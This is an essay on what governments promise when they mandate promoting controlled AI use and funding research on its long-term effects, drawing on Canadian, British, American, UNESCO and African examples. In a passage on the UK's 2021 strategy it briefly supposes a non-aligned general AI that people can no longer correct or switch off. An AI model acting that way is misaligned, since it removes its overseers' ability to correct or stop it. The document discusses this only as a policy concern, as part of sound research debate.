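# State duties to promote controlled AI use and to fund research on the long-term effects of AI

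## What a state promises when it adopts such a mandate

Governments increasingly give their ministries and agencies a mandate to encourage people to use artificial intelligence, within limits, and to study its long-term effects. A legislature can write a mandate into law and a president can sign one as an order, but such mandates appear most often in national AI strategies, government documents that set a country's goals for AI and usually have no legal force. What the state has promised depends on the mandate's wording, and at least as much on the kind of document and whether the mandate came with funding.

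On 4 June 2026, Canada's Prime Minister launched a strategy called AI for All (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) commits ministers to "track and assess the societal, labour market, and economic impacts of AI". Statistics Canada, the national statistical office, is to do this work through an existing measurement programme.

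The undertaking usefully settles who is responsible for the work, but it leaves almost everything else open because it sets no budget, no date for first results and no duty to publish. Statistics Canada already counts the businesses that use AI (12 percent between mid-2024 and mid-2025), and the wording is loose enough that the government could argue it keeps its word by continuing to count. The same wording also allows a parent, who might take "societal" to mean that researchers will follow several thousand children for a decade. By contrast, ministers also aim in the same strategy to raise business adoption of AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and anyone will be able to check then whether they succeeded.

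### Promoting use and studying it

The first half of the mandate concerns controlled use, which means using an AI system under set limits, with supervision, measurement and a way to stop it. For example, a hospital might let its radiologists use an AI reader for only one type of scan, have a doctor sign off on every result, keep a count of errors and name the person who may switch the system off. Without the error count, the hospital would still be supervising the system but would learn very little from using it.

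The way a state promotes AI use can also help it study the long-term effects. The Canadian government has promised all post-secondary students access to trusted AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks of several steps for a user. Suppose every college receives them in the same month. Four years later, graduates may write better or worse than before, and nobody will know how much of the change the agents caused. If instead a third of the colleges, chosen at random, start a year early, and all of them test their students' writing beforehand, researchers can use the colleges still waiting to estimate roughly what would have happened without the agents. Some students would get the agents a year later, and the comparison is never perfect, since students at the waiting colleges can use a chatbot at home. It also weakens once the last colleges join, because researchers can then only compare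 students with longer and shorter exposure.

Promotion without such planning produces much weaker evidence. The Government of Canada supports its approach to work by citing an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, 80 percent of whom said that AI had improved their performance. The survey shows how workers felt when asked, but not how they will fare after ten years, and it would have missed people who had already lost their jobs or left.

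Most current estimates of AI's economic impact start from lists of tasks that AI might be able to perform, according to *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), a prospectus from HM Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the new British research body they run together. To learn what AI is actually doing, the institute wants evidence on how firms deploy it, including AI companies' own data on how people use their models.

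The duty to promote AI use can also conflict with the duty to fund research on its long-term effects. A department with a 60 percent adoption target has little reason to welcome a finding that adoption does harm, and Canada says its tracking is meant to guide policy and "maximize benefits".

### Three meanings of "long-term effects"

Officials use the phrase for at least three different things, and a government can study one of them thoroughly while leaving the others alone.

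In the most literal sense, long-term effects are what prolonged use does to a person. A girl who has a chatbot's help with every essay from the age of eleven may write very well at eighteen, or she may never have learned to plan an essay by herself. To find out which, researchers have to run a longitudinal study, measuring the same people repeatedly for about as long as the effect takes to appear.

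Other effects build up in work, education and institutions without any single user noticing much. The Canadian government lists shrinking entry-level roles among the pressures on workers. If law firms hire fewer juniors because AI drafts routine contracts, the shortage of experienced lawyers will show up ten or fifteen years later, and a survey of today's lawyers would miss it. Most of the British institute's questions are about effects of this kind. HM Treasury and DSIT want it to find out how AI changes the mix of tasks in a job, how wages and the movement of workers between jobs change over time, and how income divides between labour and capital.

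The phrase can also refer to systems that nobody has built yet. In its *National AI Strategy* (2021), the UK Government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. It is non-aligned if it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, and the most serious concern is that people could no longer correct it or switch it off. Researchers can't run a longitudinal study of systems that don't exist, so they test the most advanced existing models for early signs of dangerous abilities or behaviour and try to infer what later systems might do. Several states have set up AI safety institutes for this work, and Canada's strategy includes $50 million to expand the Canadian one.

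These categories overlap at the edges. The British institute will also build scenarios of how AI abilities might develop and how that would affect jobs and public finances, which is partly a question about future systems. Still, the distinction helps in reading a budget. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a press release of 24 October, the government announced £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry, which is research on slow changes in work. It also announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, Britain's renamed safety institute, for testing and research on what AI systems can do and what risks they bring. As the Treasury describes them, neither sum is intended for studying how years of chatbot use affect a child.

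### The ladder of commitment

A government can make the same promise with very different degrees of firmness. From least to most firm, the promise can take the form of a stated aim, a funded programme, an executive order, a statute or an appropriation, which is a legislature's release of money.

The British institute shows how a state's promise can grow. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister), announced the plan for it in the annual Mais Lecture in London, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. By 8 June 2026 the institute had a prospectus, two parent ministries and a research agenda. In October Reeves's successor, John Healey, promised the £10 million a year for work on the same subject, and on 28 October he presented a Budget with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according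 to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

So the project survived a change of chancellor, which many announced projects do not. But the prospectus leaves ministers considerable discretion. They promise only that the institute will publish "selected analysis", and they state that it does not set policy. A minister could therefore withhold an unwelcome finding without breaking a promise.

A budget speech also only proposes spending, which the legislature must then approve. When Canada announced its first AI strategy, the Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) accurately said that the budget "proposes to provide" $125 million.

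| Rung | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | The government that made it, or the next one | Nothing; inaction is enough |
| Funded programme | The responsible minister or the finance ministry | A decision at the next budget round, though staff contracts and signed grants slow it down |
| Executive order | The head of government who signed it, or a successor | Another signature |
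| Statute | The legislature | A new law, or no action at all if the old one has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it |
| Appropriation | The legislature | A vote to cut it, or simply no renewal when its term ends, often after a year |

Canada's promise to track the impacts of AI ranks near the bottom. It is backed by an existing programme but not by law. The Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy*, an analysis for the arts sector, points out that the strategy has no legislative timeline.

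An aim at this level can lose the office responsible for it without anyone deciding to drop the aim. In its 2021 AI strategy, the UK Government told its Office for AI to coordinate the assessment of long-term AI risks and made the office responsible for delivering the whole strategy. Ministers later absorbed the office into a new department without needing a vote in Parliament. The aim survived because the government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, which the 2021 strategy did not oblige it to do.

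Executive orders bind agencies more tightly while they last. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things directed his economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The revocation did not undo work agencies had finished, but it removed the authority for anything they had planned for later years. Parliamentary systems mostly use cabinet decisions or ministerial directions instead, which a new government can withdraw about as easily.

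A statute is harder to remove, though how much harder varies. In the United States, repeal normally needs both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, while a British government with a solid majority can usually get a repeal through. But a statute doesn't guarantee funding. A legislature may order an agency to study AI's effects, and even permit spending on the study, without ever releasing the money. An appropriation does provide money, but only for a limited time, so a ten-year study needs a lasting instruction as well as repeated funding.

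Some governments try to get round this by announcing money far in advance. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the official summary of the earlier Canadian programme, lists $208 million over ten years (2021–22 to 2030–31) for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the programme's research side. A later parliament could still cut this funding, but taking money away from researchers who already count on it is politically harder than never funding them.

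### From Canada's first strategy to the UNESCO Recommendation

Canada's 2017 programme is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy, and the study of AI's effects was a small part of it from the beginning. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Canada AI Strategy* lists four main goals. Three concern researchers, graduates, institutes and the research community. The fourth, which is hard to audit, is "global thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI.

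In February 2018 the World Economic Forum (2018) published a warning that Canada's new AI funding would probably widen the gap between technology firms and the public interest unless the government brought in experts on the social, cultural and political consequences of technology. Without them, according to the article, the money would cut research off from critical reflection.

Later history gives that warning some support. The Government of Canada's summary of the first phase, from 2017 to 2022, lists helping to "increase understanding of the effects of advances in AI" among CIFAR's tasks. The second phase had far more money, $443.8 million in 2021 and another $174 million in 2024, and three pillars: commercialisation, standards, and talent and research. The summary of this phase no longer mentions understanding the effects of AI by name. Some of that work may continue inside CIFAR's national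 programmes, but the summary does not show whether it does. Tracking AI's impacts did not return as a separate action until the 2026 strategy.

China and Finland followed Canada with strategies of their own in the same year. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. Nearly all the strategies coded for the paper include support for AI research, though not necessarily for research into how AI affects people.

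The clearest international request for that kind of research came from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, whose member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Under paragraph 129, states should encourage and promote joint studies of "the effects of long-term interaction of people with AI systems", especially the psychological and cognitive impact on children and young people. These studies should draw on several disciplines and methods, assess how behaviour and habits change, and carefully evaluate the wider cultural and social consequences. The paragraph is in the chapter on health and social well-being, so it mainly concerns how prolonged use affects a person. Under paragraph 119, which covers slow changes in work, states should encourage and support researchers who analyse AI's impact on local labour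 markets.

Under paragraph 129, states should encourage and promote research, which is less than funding it. The paragraph has no funding clause, although others in the same document do. Paragraph 88 calls for dedicated funds from public budgets for schemes that respond to the needs of women and girls, and paragraph 118 calls for sufficient public funding for programmes that help workers whose jobs are at risk. The wording in paragraph 124 is somewhat stronger than in paragraph 129, as it says states should "establish" research on harms to mental health, such as depression, social isolation and addiction.

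None of this is binding, so a government that does nothing about paragraph 129 breaks no law. The Polish National Commission for UNESCO describes a UNESCO recommendation as a set of guidelines that each state carries out in a way suited to its own circumstances. Member states, including those that have done nothing, must still report to UNESCO on how they are implementing the recommendation, at intervals that its General Conference sets.

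## Which duties a state can reasonably accept

Each government therefore decides for itself whether to accept a duty to fund research on the long-term effects of AI. The economic argument for such a duty is that nobody is likely to do enough of this research without public money.

### Why a state should pay for this knowledge

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Findings about the long-term effects of AI come close to meeting this definition. If an AI company paid for a ten-year study of chatbots and children's writing and published it, every competitor could use the results for free. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that companies and countries together spend too little on AI safety in general, because each can benefit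 from what others spend.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms have less incentive to invest against harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Most long-term effects fit this description. Underinvestment may not affect the whole industry equally, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not capture the full value of its investment.

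Some direct evidence of a gap also comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. A search of titles and abstracts found high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion in only 4 percent of the companies' papers. Six company papers dealt with how models behave towards users and influence them, and none dealt with addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

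A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and this one does not cover the most recent models. The universities also reached only 6 percent, although they have no product to protect, which is a problem for the economic argument. One likely reason is that the companies hold the records of how people use their models. If so, a state that only gives universities more money will get less than it hopes for, because researchers also need data.

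The public-good argument shows that somebody other than the firms should pay for research, but a country can wait for other countries to pay, just as a firm can wait for its competitors. There are also remedies besides grants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls public grants essential for exploratory safety research, but suggests that compulsory insurance for AI firms could also help if the insurers funded research jointly.

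A government has a more direct reason to study AI if it uses AI itself. In 2025, 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, including 445 in the highest-impact category, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the official total as 3,611 and reports that agencies had deployed or piloted about half. When an agency relies on a model to help decide who receives a benefit, the long-term effects on claimants result from the state's own conduct, so the state cannot reasonably leave it to the company that sold the model to study them.

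There is also a democratic reason for a duty to fund long-term research. A child who was eleven in 2026 cannot vote in most countries until 2033, and a minister who faces an election in four years gets little credit for a study that reports in fifteen. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called the relevance of fairness between generations to states' climate duties "undisputable". The court relied on climate treaties that mention future generations, so its opinion creates no duty concerning AI. People in the future may also gain a great deal from AI, so their interests support gathering good evidence more clearly than imposing restrictions.

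### Collingridge's dilemma

The timing of the research matters because of a problem David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

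*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time the damage was clear, other technologies depended on the car, and changing one of them meant changing many others.

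Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they can correct rather than count on better forecasting to solve this problem. A choice is correctable if they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect his practical advice, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding large fixed costs. A ministry that follows this advice would try AI agents in some colleges on a short contract before committing every college to one supplier for ten years.

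Research helps with only half of the dilemma. A good study can reveal a mistake sooner, but if schools have by then rebuilt their courses and exams around AI, change will already be expensive. A state that funds research while promoting AI in ways it can't reverse may understand a problem well and still be unable to fix it.

Croy points out that keeping decisions correctable, as Collingridge recommends, costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. He answers that prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could foresee the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. He therefore asks only that some of the options a society is developing be easy to correct, which is less than Collingridge asked. This rule seems more workable for AI, where governments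 can already draw on a few years of experience with chatbots and a longer record with social media.

### The objections and how far the replies go

Much of the research on AI's long-term effects requires no prediction, because longitudinal studies measure effects as they appear. Some critics doubt that anyone can predict effects decades ahead, and their case is stronger against research on systems that nobody has built, since experts disagree widely even about when to expect them. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: keep rules flexible enough to follow the evidence, or investigate early which futures might unfold under different rules. The findings of such early investigations are conditional on the rules assumed, and a minister who reads them as forecasts will misuse them.

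AI laboratories know more about AI than ministries do. They have much of the research talent and, as Strauss and colleagues point out, the usage logs, incident reports and internal test results. But they do not always have a reason to share unwelcome findings. Four unnamed people told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research.

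Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) were similarly torn. They valued the industry's data and researchers, but several doubted its neutrality. Research on social media is a discouraging precedent. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) estimates that only one in five prominent papers was likely free of industry ties, counting those of reviewers and editors as well as authors. The laboratories' advantage is therefore a reason for a state to seek access to their data and pay for independent analysis rather than do nothing, especially as governments hold school, tax and health records that no laboratory has.

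Whether the money has better uses depends on the amount and on what the findings could change. A study has little value if the minister would make the same decision whatever it found. When a decision does depend on the findings, useful research need not cost much by government standards. In *Expert Survey* (2025), on research into AI reliability and security, respondents counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. Those are technical subjects, though, and following thousands of children for a decade has its own costs. Economists' models of optimal spending can help set the sum, but the objection is a sound warning against promising a large amount in advance.

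A more political complaint is that worry about the distant future distracts from harm AI is doing now. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern with existential risk, together with commercial motives, has drawn researchers' attention away from systems already in use. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the public is distracted in this way. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The warnings increased fear of catastrophe, but participants still worried much more about present problems such as bias and job losses, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

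That result is reassuring about voters, who can worry about two things at once, but it is little evidence about budgets, since a ministry can't spend the same money twice. The conflict is smaller for research on the slow effects of existing systems, because a ten-year study of how chatbots affect children has to begin with how they affect children this year. It remains where a ministry must choose between such a study and tests of the most advanced models. Separate budget lines would at least make that choice visible.

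Caution could make a country lose its lead in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind competitors that put speed first. Measuring the effects of AI does not slow its development much, but introducing it in stages has the drawback of making some people wait. However, Brookings lists low public trust among the things that slow AI adoption in US agencies. Shah (2026), in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, argues that a technology needs society's permission to operate, and cites the British backlash against genetically modified food in the 1990s. Shah has an interest in this argument as head of the British Academy, which represents the disciplines that would do much of the research. The backlash does show that a country can lose time by ignoring public doubts, though it does not prove that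 more research would have prevented the backlash.

The last objection, a constitutional one, is that one parliament should not bind the next. A later parliament can repeal a statute that orders a study, although a long spending commitment does limit its choices. Ordering no study also limits later parliaments. A government that wants to know in 2040 how AI changed the way children learn to write will need measurements from before most of them used it, and by then it will be too late to collect them. A modest study now, which a later government may stop, leaves that government with more choices than no study would.

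### Duties of means and duties of result

A duty of means obliges a state to make a defined effort, and a duty of result obliges it to bring about an outcome. Suppose a law tells a health ministry to fund a ten-year study of AI companions and loneliness. The ministry meets this duty by funding the study properly, even if the study finds nothing. If the law instead required the ministry to ensure that AI companions never increase loneliness, any increase would put it in breach, however hard it had tried to prevent one.

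International lawyers usually call a duty of means an obligation of "conduct". In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as one of conduct, because a state "cannot be under an obligation to succeed, whatever the circumstances". The state must use all means reasonably available to it, including precautionary measures, risk assessments and vigilance in enforcing the rules. The court called the standard for climate change stringent. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a state acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal. A duty of means can therefore be demanding, provided that someone defines the effort it requires.

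Some duties of result are also realistic. *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, gives the submission of national emissions inventories as an example of an obligation of result. A state can deliver an inventory because it writes the document itself. The same is true of a report on the effects of AI, so a legislature can safely require the report by a certain date, but it should not require any particular finding.

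### Four tests for five duties

Four practical tests help more than the distinction between means and result in deciding which duties are reasonable. The state should be able to perform the duty without depending on people it cannot command. Outsiders, such as journalists or opposition politicians, should be able to check from public information whether the state has kept it. The state should be able to afford it even in a bad budget year. Finally, a later government should be able to change the duty openly when the evidence changes.

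| Duty | Within the state's power | Checkable by outsiders | Affordable | Revisable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To study long-term effects | Yes | Only if the duty names subjects, dates and a minimum effort | Yes, since the scale can vary | Yes, though stopping a long study early wastes part of it | Passes if specific |
| To publish the findings | Yes, for research that the state runs or funds | Yes, if there is a deadline | Yes | Yes | Passes |
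| To spend a fixed share of a budget | Yes, for the legislature | Yes, if the law defines what counts | Depends on the share and on the budget it comes from | Only with a review date | Passes with conditions |
| To respond to the findings | Yes | Yes, if the response is written and has a deadline | Yes, since a minister may decline to act | Yes | Passes |
| To prevent all long-term harm | No | Not for decades, if ever | No, since the cost has no limit | No, since any exception defeats it | Fails |

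Whether a state can reasonably accept a duty depends largely on the wording. Canada's undertaking to "track and assess" the impacts of AI is too vague to pass the second test. A duty would pass if it required the government to begin a study of at least 5,000 children by 2028, follow them for ten years and report every two years, provided the government can afford it.

The duty to publish costs the least of the five and is probably the best protection against a government that dislikes what it learns. It needs a short list of exceptions, for personal data and for details that would help an attacker. Without one, ministers can choose what the public sees, as they can with the work of Britain's AI Economics Institute. Companies may supply data only if some of it stays confidential, so officials should settle what they can publish before the study starts.

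A commitment to spend a fixed share on research into AI's long-term effects is easy to check, since anyone can compare two numbers. It needs a definition of what counts, so that a finance ministry can't reach the share by relabeling existing projects. It also needs a review date, because a share that suits today's questions may be too large or too small in eight years.

A duty to respond should require the minister to state in writing, by a deadline, what the government will do about a finding and why. British ministers already do something similar when they answer parliamentary committee reports, normally within two months. If the law instead required the minister to act on every finding, one weak study could force a bad policy. A minister who only has to respond can send an empty reply, but it will be on the record and critics can cite it.

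Officials may still neglect a duty that passes the tests. The US government's budget office requires agencies to report how they manage the risks of their high-impact AI uses, but Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85 percent of such uses in operation. The agencies were clearly able to provide it. Because the inventory of AI uses is public, researchers could count the omissions.

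A state can't reasonably accept a duty to prevent all long-term harm from AI, however the duty is worded. Many of the effects on a country's people depend on developers abroad and on what users do in private. Some harm will also come with benefits that the same people want, so a government that took the duty literally would have to forbid nearly all AI use. Even for climate change, where the court regarded the risk as indisputably established, it asked states to act diligently rather than to guarantee success. For AI, whose long-term effects are much less certain, a state can reasonably promise to take proportionate steps against serious harms that it knows of or could foresee, and to say what those steps are.

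### What a state with a small budget can owe

Most countries have no company that builds the most advanced models, and many have other pressing needs. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined how African governments handle these constraints. They gathered 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They judged the sample too small and too varied for automated text analysis, so they read every document in full and coded it by hand. They rated each strategy on its general tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the detail of its implementation plans.

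All thirteen national strategies were rated high for development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's were rated high for safety. The strategies of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania were rated low for safety. Where governments discussed safety, they mostly meant near-term problems such as disinformation, data privacy and biased algorithms. Iluobe and Selvan found little on the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of more capable systems.

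The ratings rest on the two researchers' judgement, and they measure what governments say in public, which can be more ambitious than what officials can do. A country's score can also depend on the document. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its speeches scored low. The sample also leans towards more active governments, since most African states have no AI strategy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) counts only about 13 of the African Union's 55 members with a strategy or draft policy.

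One explanation is that safety is a luxury, which a government buys after it has paid for clinics and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, but object that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening, and that choices made now about infrastructure and suppliers will be hard to reverse. This is Collingridge's point again, and it matters more for a country that buys its systems abroad and has little influence over their design. The luxury argument is stronger against expensive research than against giving the subject any attention.

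International law offers a sensible way to scale the duty. In the climate opinion, the measures that diligence requires vary with each state's capabilities. Similarly, the United Nations committee on economic, social and cultural rights, CESCR (1990), said that under the treaty it monitors, limited resources may delay full realisation of the rights, but a state must still take "deliberate, concrete and targeted" steps within a reasonably short time. Neither text concerns AI research, but by analogy they suggest that a poor state must do less than a rich one, though it must still do something.

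A small state could add a few questions about AI to an existing household survey and repeat them every two or three years. It could test pupils' writing before it brings AI tutors into schools, publish the results and respond to them in writing. Its ministries could require access to usage data when they buy AI systems, though a small buyer may have to negotiate jointly with neighbouring states. A duty to spend a fixed share of the research budget on AI is harder to justify, because that share may be too small to pay for a single useful study.

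A small state does not need to run its own tests of the most advanced models either. Blomquist and colleagues argue that broad cooperation should not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and the states with the most influence over them. The results of such tests are also useful to countries that did not pay for them. A state can rely less on foreign work to understand local effects. Iluobe and Selvan cite research which found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ. Zambia, for example, can use a British institute's tests of a new model, but those tests are unlikely to show how ten years of AI tutoring affects Zambian pupils.

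## How the aims appear in national AI strategies

National AI strategies are a good place to check whether governments plan to take on these duties, because they record what ministers were willing to promise in public, often before anyone had drafted a law. Two comparisons from 2026 cover what the strategies have in common and what states have set up. Neither gives the number of governments that have promised to study how AI affects people over many years, so finding that number still requires reading the strategies themselves.

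### What 74 strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin looked for a national AI strategy in 205 countries and territories. They counted a document only if it was strictly about AI and covered the whole country, which left out general digital strategies and plans for a single field such as defence. Of the 95 countries that had a strategy, ten had not made the text accessible. The researchers dropped another 11 strategies because they were not in English, leaving 74.

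They read the strategies twice. First they listed the recurring goals, approaches and principles as codes. Then they marked each code as present or absent in each strategy and copied the supporting text into a spreadsheet.

| Element | Type | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
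| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Encouraging public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

The figure of 71 covers more than research on AI's effects, because Faveri and Bhasin count laboratories, more graduates, collaboration and the transfer of knowledge as support for research. Spain's 2024 strategy qualified partly because it mentioned new university courses and more collaboration between public and private researchers. A government could qualify by paying engineers to build better models, without funding any study of how those models affect users. The codebook has separate entries for anticipating changes in the labour market and in society, which would be far more useful here, but Faveri and Bhasin discuss no totals for them.

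Because a code is either present or absent, one sentence about research counts as much as a ten-year programme with a budget. The low figure for human rights covers only strategies that make human rights a goal. The codebook has another entry for rights as a principle, so the other 51 strategies did not necessarily ignore human rights.

Leaving out texts in other languages probably skews the results somewhat. The paper's appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as non-English, including those of six Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Only 11 strategies were left out, so some of the 20 presumably exist in translation. The paper also reports no test of whether two people would code the same passage the same way.

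Strategies may share wording simply because officials borrowed it. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies follow the African Union's strategy especially closely, and suggest that governments with few AI specialists may have used it as a template.

Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", meaning ethical language without real commitments behind it. Their counts are compatible with that, since nearly every strategy endorses ethical use and far fewer encourage public consultation. But the counts come from the texts alone, and showing that a government was ethics washing would require comparing its strategy with its actions.

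### What 24 countries have set up

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, provides part of that comparison because it examines laws, public bodies and recorded actions as well as strategies. It covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the systems companies build on them. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026.

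The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a national AI safety research body. The answers place the country in one of five tiers on each indicator, and the top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements". Nearly half of the countries reached those two tiers for safety research and risk assessment, and about two-thirds did for setting technical standards, but only about a quarter did for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

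"Nearly half" is less impressive because countries can reach the second tier for safety research without dedicated funding. To qualify, a country needs a national research body or programme, at least one official safety or risk report since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official method for classifying risks.

The sample also favours richer countries. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income, and the team chose countries partly for the availability of public information. The global share is therefore probably lower. This result also cannot be subtracted from the 71 of 74 strategies that support research, because the two studies cover different countries and count different things.

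The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Two of the three leaders of the programme behind the report work at Chinese institutions, Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from the conference and from Chinese research institutions. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, along with the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. China is one of the countries assessed, and some of the companies are subject to the rules in question. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the team published its criteria and gave no country an overall score or rank. But a reader with a stake in one country's result has reason to check the underlying documents.

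Public documents also limit what any team could establish. The researchers answered "no" whenever they found no evidence, but they warn that an arrangement may still exist. A defence ministry may test models in secret, or a small ministry may never post its reports online. The researchers could also overestimate an institute that has an impressive website but few staff. They did not treat the adoption of a rule as proof of enforcement and looked instead for records of action since January 2024, though a published report does not show whether a minister read it.

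None of the assessment's 22 indicators is about research into AI's long-term effects on people, even though the assessment describes effects on employment and education as building up gradually and recommends sustained monitoring. A country could therefore reach the top tier on every indicator without tracking any group of pupils or workers over time.

### Britain's promises of 2021

The actions listed in the UK's 2021 AI strategy are more informative than its better-known sentence on artificial general intelligence. The government promised to establish "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" within six months to increase its awareness of AI safety. In the longer term, it would work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The Office for AI's review of long-term risk would also assess how much technical expertise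 the government had. Ministers promised a delivery plan before the end of the year and regular quantitative indicators, so that others could hold them to account.

Several of these came late. The government published its delivery plan in July 2022. The white paper on AI regulation, promised for early 2022, came out in March 2023 and again listed horizon scanning among the things the government would do. Ministers had set no deadline for their promise on catastrophic risk, and the AI Safety Institute went well beyond it, though the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably had more to do with the institute's founding than the strategy did. The 2021 text may have helped officials argue that catastrophic risk was already part of government policy, though this is hard to prove.

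The strategy did less for people who use AI every day. Ministers wrote that the country needed tools to understand AI's "most subtle impacts", but none of the ten actions at the end of that chapter concerns how prolonged use changes people. The government did not commit to studying even the slow changes in work until five years later, with the AI Economics Institute.

### American research plans from 2016 to 2025

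The United States has a longer series of documents to compare. Three are research plans, which set out the kinds of AI research federal agencies should fund, and the fourth is a broader action plan.

The Obama administration published the first of these strategies, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), with a companion report on policy in which officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The passage appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with such systems. The officials argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified, namely deal with the security,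 privacy and safety problems of existing systems and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

That view was defensible in 2016, and it did include research. But it works only as long as the same measures serve both purposes. Better privacy protection, for example, does little to show whether people could correct or switch off a much more capable system.

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan of 2016 uses the public-good argument to steer federal money towards areas that industry would neglect. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Two of the plan's seven strategies concern the ethical, legal and social implications of AI and the safety of AI systems. But the plan makes only two recommendations, for a framework to coordinate investments and a study of the research workforce, and neither reserves money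 for safety or social effects.

Officials did follow up on coordination. In 2016, no working group in the federal computing research programme was specifically responsible for coordinating AI research. By 2023 there was one, and it reported how much agencies were investing.

In 2019 the Trump administration updated the plan, keeping its structure and adding an eighth strategy on partnerships with companies and others. The president had signed an order that February, and its first directive was for agencies to prioritise AI research in their yearly budgets, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). The directive covered AI research in general, so an agency could obey it fully without spending anything on long-term effects.

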